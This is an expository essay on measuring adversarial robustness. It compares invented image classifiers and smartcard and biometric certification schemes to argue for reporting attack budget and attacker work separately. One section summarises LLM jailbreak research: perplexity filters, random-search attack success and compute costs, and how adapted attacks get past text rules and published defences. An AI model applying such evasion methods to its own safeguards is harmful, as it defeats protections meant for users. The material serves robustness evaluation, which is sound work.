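> On [task], the classifier gets [clean accuracy] of unaltered inputs right. An attacker with [access] may submit [allowed set] and uses up to [work] per input, [including or excluding] attack development. With the best of [attacks] as of [date], the attacker succeeds on [success rate] of the inputs the classifier gets right unaltered. A verifier certifies [share] of all test inputs for the same allowed set.

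Here is the sentence filled in for an invented classifier, A:

> Classifier A correctly labels all 1,000 unaltered test images in a ten-class image task. An attacker who sees only A's labels, may change each colour value by at most 8/255 and makes up to 100,000 queries per image, excluding attack development, succeeds on 35% of those images. This result uses the best of three attacks adapted to A as of December 2026. A verifier certifies 45% of all test images for the same set of allowed changes.

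A table then gives the success rates at other budgets and amounts of work. Most of these rates take little extra computation, because an evaluator who runs an attack for 100,000 queries and records when it first succeeds on each image also knows the success rate after 1,000 queries. But an attack tuned for a long search may start slowly, so the evaluator should also run one tuned for a short search.

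RobustBench already publishes most of what such a statement needs. For its certified five-layer network, it gives the clean accuracy, the budget, the attack used and the certified share. A reader can calculate AutoAttack's 27% success rate from the published accuracies. RobustBench doesn't list the attacker's work, which a reader has to look up in AutoAttack's standard settings. On a ten-class task, those settings allow up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image.

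### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose a second invented classifier, B, also gets every unaltered test image right. Evaluators attack both classifiers with access only to their labels and measure these success rates:

| Budget | Queries per image | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 4/255 | 100,000 | 10% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| 8/255 | 100,000 | 35% | 60% |

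At both budgets, B looks better after 1,000 queries and A looks better after 100,000. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy at 8/255 would list A at 70% and B at 95% if its attack stopped after 1,000 queries, and A at 65% and B at 40% if the attack ran for 100,000.

Doubling the budget makes attacks on classifier A much more successful, but using a hundred times as many queries raises their success rate by only 5 percentage points. The short attack on A finds most of the adversarial examples that the long one does. Classifier B has more known adversarial examples, but attackers need many queries to find most of them. A limit of 1,000 queries per image would therefore help B's owner far more than A's.

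To choose between the classifiers, we need to consider which attackers are likely. Write s(ε, w) for the success rate at budget ε and work w, and p(ε, w) for the share of attackers we expect at that pair. The expected success rate is

S = Σ p(ε, w) · s(ε, w)

One classifier is better outright only if the attackers' success rate against it is no higher than against the other at every pair of budget and work, and lower at one or more. Its expected rate is then no higher, whatever mix of attackers we assume. If each classifier has the lower rate at some pairs, the choice depends on the attackers we expect, because either classifier would be the better choice if every attacker were at a pair where its rate is lower.

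Suppose a share q of attackers can make 100,000 queries and the rest can make 1,000. At a budget of 8/255, the expected success rate is (30 + 5q)% against A and (5 + 55q)% against B. These rates are equal at q = 0.5, so B is the better choice if fewer than half of the attackers can make 100,000 queries. At 4/255, the rates are (5 + 5q)% and (2 + 38q)%, so B is better only if fewer than one attacker in eleven can make that many.

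When clean accuracies differ, the rule should compare total error under attack instead of success rate, because the success rate covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. AutoAttack succeeds on 27% of these inputs for RobustBench's certified network and 21% for its top-ranked one, but the networks' accuracies under attack are 33% and 74%. For a clean accuracy c and a success rate s, the total error is 1 − c(1 − s).

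A small test can also create a false difference. With 100 test images, B's advantage at 4/255 after 1,000 queries would be the difference between two and five successful attacks, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 images, it would be the difference between 20 and 50, which is much stronger evidence.

The rule covers only the pairs in the table. Somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, B becomes easier to attack than A, but the table doesn't show where. An owner planning a limit of 10,000 queries would need a row for that number.

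### Why distance has no price in queries

Combining budget and work into one score by converting budget into queries would require knowing how many extra queries make up for a budget that is smaller by 1/255, at the same success rate. This number differs between classifiers and attacks, and it can change as an attack proceeds.

In the HopSkipJump experiment described earlier, the attack needed extra queries at a rate of about 1,000 per 1/255 reduction in median distance between 1,000 and 5,000 total queries, and about 21,000 per 1/255 between 5,000 and 20,000. The older Boundary Attack needed about 700 per 1/255 in both ranges on the same network, but its changes to the images were much larger.

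For some classifiers, budget and work do not trade off at any finite rate. An attacker on the hash classifier needs the same number of trials at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255, so a larger budget in that range does not reduce the work. If an image has a certificate at 8/255, an attacker needs a larger budget no matter how much work they do.

Converting both quantities into money doesn't usually help, because only the queries have a price. The evaluator sets the limit on the change to an image, and the attacker can't pay to exceed it.

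Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, do combine distance and time. They point out that an attack that takes days is of little use against a system working in real time, and define the attacker's budget as

B = distance + θ × T

where T is the compute time needed to produce the adversarial example and θ is the importance of time relative to distance. Setting θ to 0 gives the usual definition, which ignores time. The researchers tried values up to 2 and said that the right value depends on the attacker.

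They used this budget to compare attacks rather than classifiers. They split eight known attacks into components, such as the loss function and the rule for taking steps, and recombined these into 576 attacks. They ranked each attack by how closely its curve of accuracy against budget followed the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget.

On MNIST, the ranking of ℓ∞ attacks was similar at every θ, while the ranking of ℓ2 attacks changed gradually as θ rose. For ℓ0 attacks, giving any weight to time produced a substantially different ranking from giving it none, so the choice of θ can change which attack ranks best.

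Adding distance and time into a single budget can also hide a useful attack. The table shows this combined budget for three invented attacks at three values of θ.

| Attack | Distance | Seconds | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

The slow attack has the lowest total when θ is below about 0.44, and the fast attack has the lowest when θ is higher, so the middle attack never has the lowest. But the middle attack is the only one that works if the attacker may change an input by at most 0.4 and has 0.7 seconds. Setting separate limits on distance and time would reveal this, but trying every θ wouldn't.

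A combined budget also leaves the allowed set undefined. With θ = 1 and a total of 0.5, an altered image at a distance of 0.4 is within the budget if the attacker finds it in 0.1 seconds, but not in 0.2 seconds. The classifier makes the same mistake either way. With a faster chip, the attacker could bring the image within the budget without changing it.

### A limit on text and a limit on computation

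*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) sets separate limits on perturbation budget and attacker work. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. To count in the paper's test, a jailbreak has to produce an answer that another model classifies as harmful, look enough like ordinary text, and take fewer than 10^19 FLOPs to find. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, that much computation would take about 28 hours and cost $56. A later version of the paper keeps the requirement that the prompt look like ordinary text, but reports FLOPs without capping them.

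The text rule uses counts of neighbouring tokens in a collection of one trillion tokens. From these counts, Boreiko and colleagues estimate how likely each token is to follow the one before it. A stretch of eight tokens has seven such probabilities, p₁ to p₇, and its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₇))^(1/7)

Every eight-token stretch of a jailbreak must have a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. If every token in a stretch has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its perplexity is 1,000.

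For text, this rule replaces the ball as the definition of the allowed set. The jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request, and a program can check the rule by looking up counts. The threshold can also serve as ε, because a stricter threshold allows only a subset of what a looser one allows. When the threshold was tightened so that 95% of ordinary text passed instead of 99.9%, the researchers' best attack struggled to exceed 25% success against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

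They also compared their rule with one that uses Llama 2's own probabilities. They set both thresholds to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts, adapted a random-search attack to each rule, and report results for 50 harmful requests.

| Text rule | Attack success rate | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Counts of neighbouring tokens | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| Llama 2's own probabilities | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 |

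The attack had the same success rate under both rules but took 4.5 times as much computation under the second. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the second rule gives a false sense of robustness, because an evaluator with limited computation may stop before finding jailbreaks that exist.

Their concern is a good reason not to report success under a single compute limit. It is a weaker objection to reporting work, since a reader who sees both columns can tell that the second rule stopped no more attacks than the first and that the extra work provides little protection. At the rates used above, the median attack costs about 29 cents under the first rule and $1.30 under the second.

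The researchers tried several variants of each attack and reported the best, but the FLOP counts don't include that development work. They cover only the marginal work of running an attack that has already been adapted. An attacker starting from scratch would have to do some of the development too.

A rule about which text is allowed also has to suit the people who use the system. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, their rule rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but 0.3% of the English originals and none of the Chinese versions. The rule tests only how common the token pairs are, so it would probably reject many harmless Finnish prompts too. A provider with Finnish users might have to switch the filter off for them. Attackers could then submit text outside the allowed set that was tested, and the published success rates would no longer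 apply.

### Ratings for smartcards and biometric matchers

Security certifiers already grade attacks by the effort they take. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calls this grade attack potential. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the factors as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity.

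Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from the secure-chip industry association GlobalPlatform, gives the score bands for smartcards. A card gets no rating if an attack worth 15 points or fewer succeeds. It counts as resistant to attackers with basic potential if the easiest successful attack scores 16 to 20, enhanced-basic at 21 to 24, moderate at 25 to 30, and high at 31 or more.

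The smartcard method scores the work of devising an attack separately from the work of using it, which is close to the distinction between fixed and marginal work. Evaluators of hardware security boxes also score the two separately. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* explains that certificate users need to know how much effort an attack still takes after, for example, someone has published a script.

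Adding the two scores, as JIL then instructs, hides this information from anyone who sees only the total. Suppose one attack scores 20 for devising it and 5 for using it, and another scores 5 and 20, so both total 25. The first is much more dangerous to a company with a million devices in use, because an attacker does the hard part once and repeats the easy part on each device. A two-axis statement should therefore report fixed and marginal work separately.

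Biometric certification adds an error rate. A biometric matcher is a classifier with two labels, "accept" and "reject", that decides whether a face or fingerprint belongs to the enrolled person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, certifies such matchers. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) grades attacks with fake faces and fingerprints by the effort needed:

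| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Example for a face matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photograph |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask |
| C | More than a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | Silicone mask |

The grade also reflects how hard it is to obtain the photograph, fingerprint or recording that the attacker copies. An attack's level is the highest that any one factor reaches. An attack that requires a detailed 3D scan of the victim's face is therefore Level C, even if a layman can carry it out with ordinary equipment.

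To certify a matcher, a laboratory tests six types of Level A attack and eight types of Level B attack. It makes a fake of each type for each of 15 people and presents every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type. For the lower certification levels, BioLevels 1 and 1+, the matcher may accept at most 15% of attempts of any one type, or 22 out of 150. For BioLevels 2 and 2+, the limit is 7%, or 10 out of 150.

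The FIDO Alliance sets a separate limit on how often the matcher may accept another person who is not trying to imitate the enrolled user. The limit is 1% or 0.01% depending on the level, but the document's main table and its text assign the stricter figure to different levels. The requirements note that this rate provides no information about deliberate attacks, so it is comparable to an image classifier's clean accuracy.

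According to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, a fingerprint sensor made by Elan Microelectronics accepted fewer than 1% of fakes in a total of 2,100 attempts across 14 types of attack. The certification test covers attacks at Levels A and B but not Level C, so an expert with custom equipment and a month to prepare might do much better.

These tests also limit the attacker to an allowed set, defined not by an ε but by the requirement to present something to the sensor. They don't cover feeding a fake video directly into the software. For remote identity checks, the laboratory only verifies that the vendor has documented its protections against this.

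The number of attempts also affects the attacker's chance of success. Face matchers for remote identity checks may accept up to 7% of the fakes of any one type, and must allow no more than five attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 7% acceptance rate would get through with probability 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. Repeated attempts with the same fake probably aren't independent, so this is a rough guide. A robustness statement that gives the success rate per attempt but not the number of attempts omits part of the attacker's work.

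### Work figures go out of date

One objection to publishing work figures is that better attacks will soon make them wrong. The FIDO Alliance expects its own grades to change, and writes that an attack's level may shift as knowledge of how to carry it out spreads. Its 2023 revision added deepfake videos to the tests at Levels A and B, and Level A now includes videos that a cheap tool makes from a single photograph. ENISA also revises its guidance for smartcards. It published *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* in January 2024 and last updated it in December 2025.

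Figures for the work needed to attack a classifier can change quickly. In the ResNet-50 test described earlier, the newest attack succeeded within 100 queries more than twice as often as the older RayS attack. An owner who had set a 100-query limit based on the RayS result would have greatly overestimated how much protection the limit gave.

This is a reason to date the figures and to describe them accurately, as upper bounds on the work required. Similarly, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve with the same work. (Both bounds are subject to sampling error when we apply them to inputs outside the test.)

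Better attacks lower measured robust accuracy as well as the attacker's work, so leaving out the work wouldn't make a robustness claim last longer. The statement lists the certified share separately because only that share is safe from new attacks.

### Weak attacks make defences look expensive to break

More seriously, a designer can make a defence look hard to attack by testing it with a poor attack. The reported work may then be thousands of times what an attacker needs. An attack that succeeds against one model may be a poor test of another. The ten ℓ2 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues found best against an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one.

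Boreiko and colleagues found a similar problem with text. Their rule reduced the success of two leading unmodified attacks to almost zero. When the researchers made both attacks discard candidates that broke the rule, the attacks worked again and remained the most successful of the five tested. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences whose original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

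Evaluators therefore need to adapt the attacks to the defence before measuring work, and to list the adaptations in the statement. For certification, the FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to tailor four of the eight Level B attack types to the product's technology. If adapted attacks still fail after 100,000 queries, the evaluator should report "no success within 100,000 queries" and list the attacks used. Calling the defence "infeasible to attack" would require an argument that covers attacks nobody has tried.

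Even with adapted attacks, some entries in a table are more likely to change than others. In the invented example, the success rate against B at 8/255 is 5% after 1,000 queries and 60% after 100,000. The longer attack proves that at least 60% of the images have adversarial examples within the budget. A better attack might find one for each of these images within 1,000 queries, which would raise B's 5% to at least 60%.

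The corresponding rates for A are 30% and 35%. Because 45% of the test images are certified for A at 8/255, no attack within that budget can succeed on more than 55% of the images. That is lower than the 60% that attackers have already achieved against B. On these test images, A will therefore remain the better choice against attackers at 8/255 who can make 100,000 queries, whatever new attacks appear. B's advantage against attackers who can make only 1,000 queries is not guaranteed to last.
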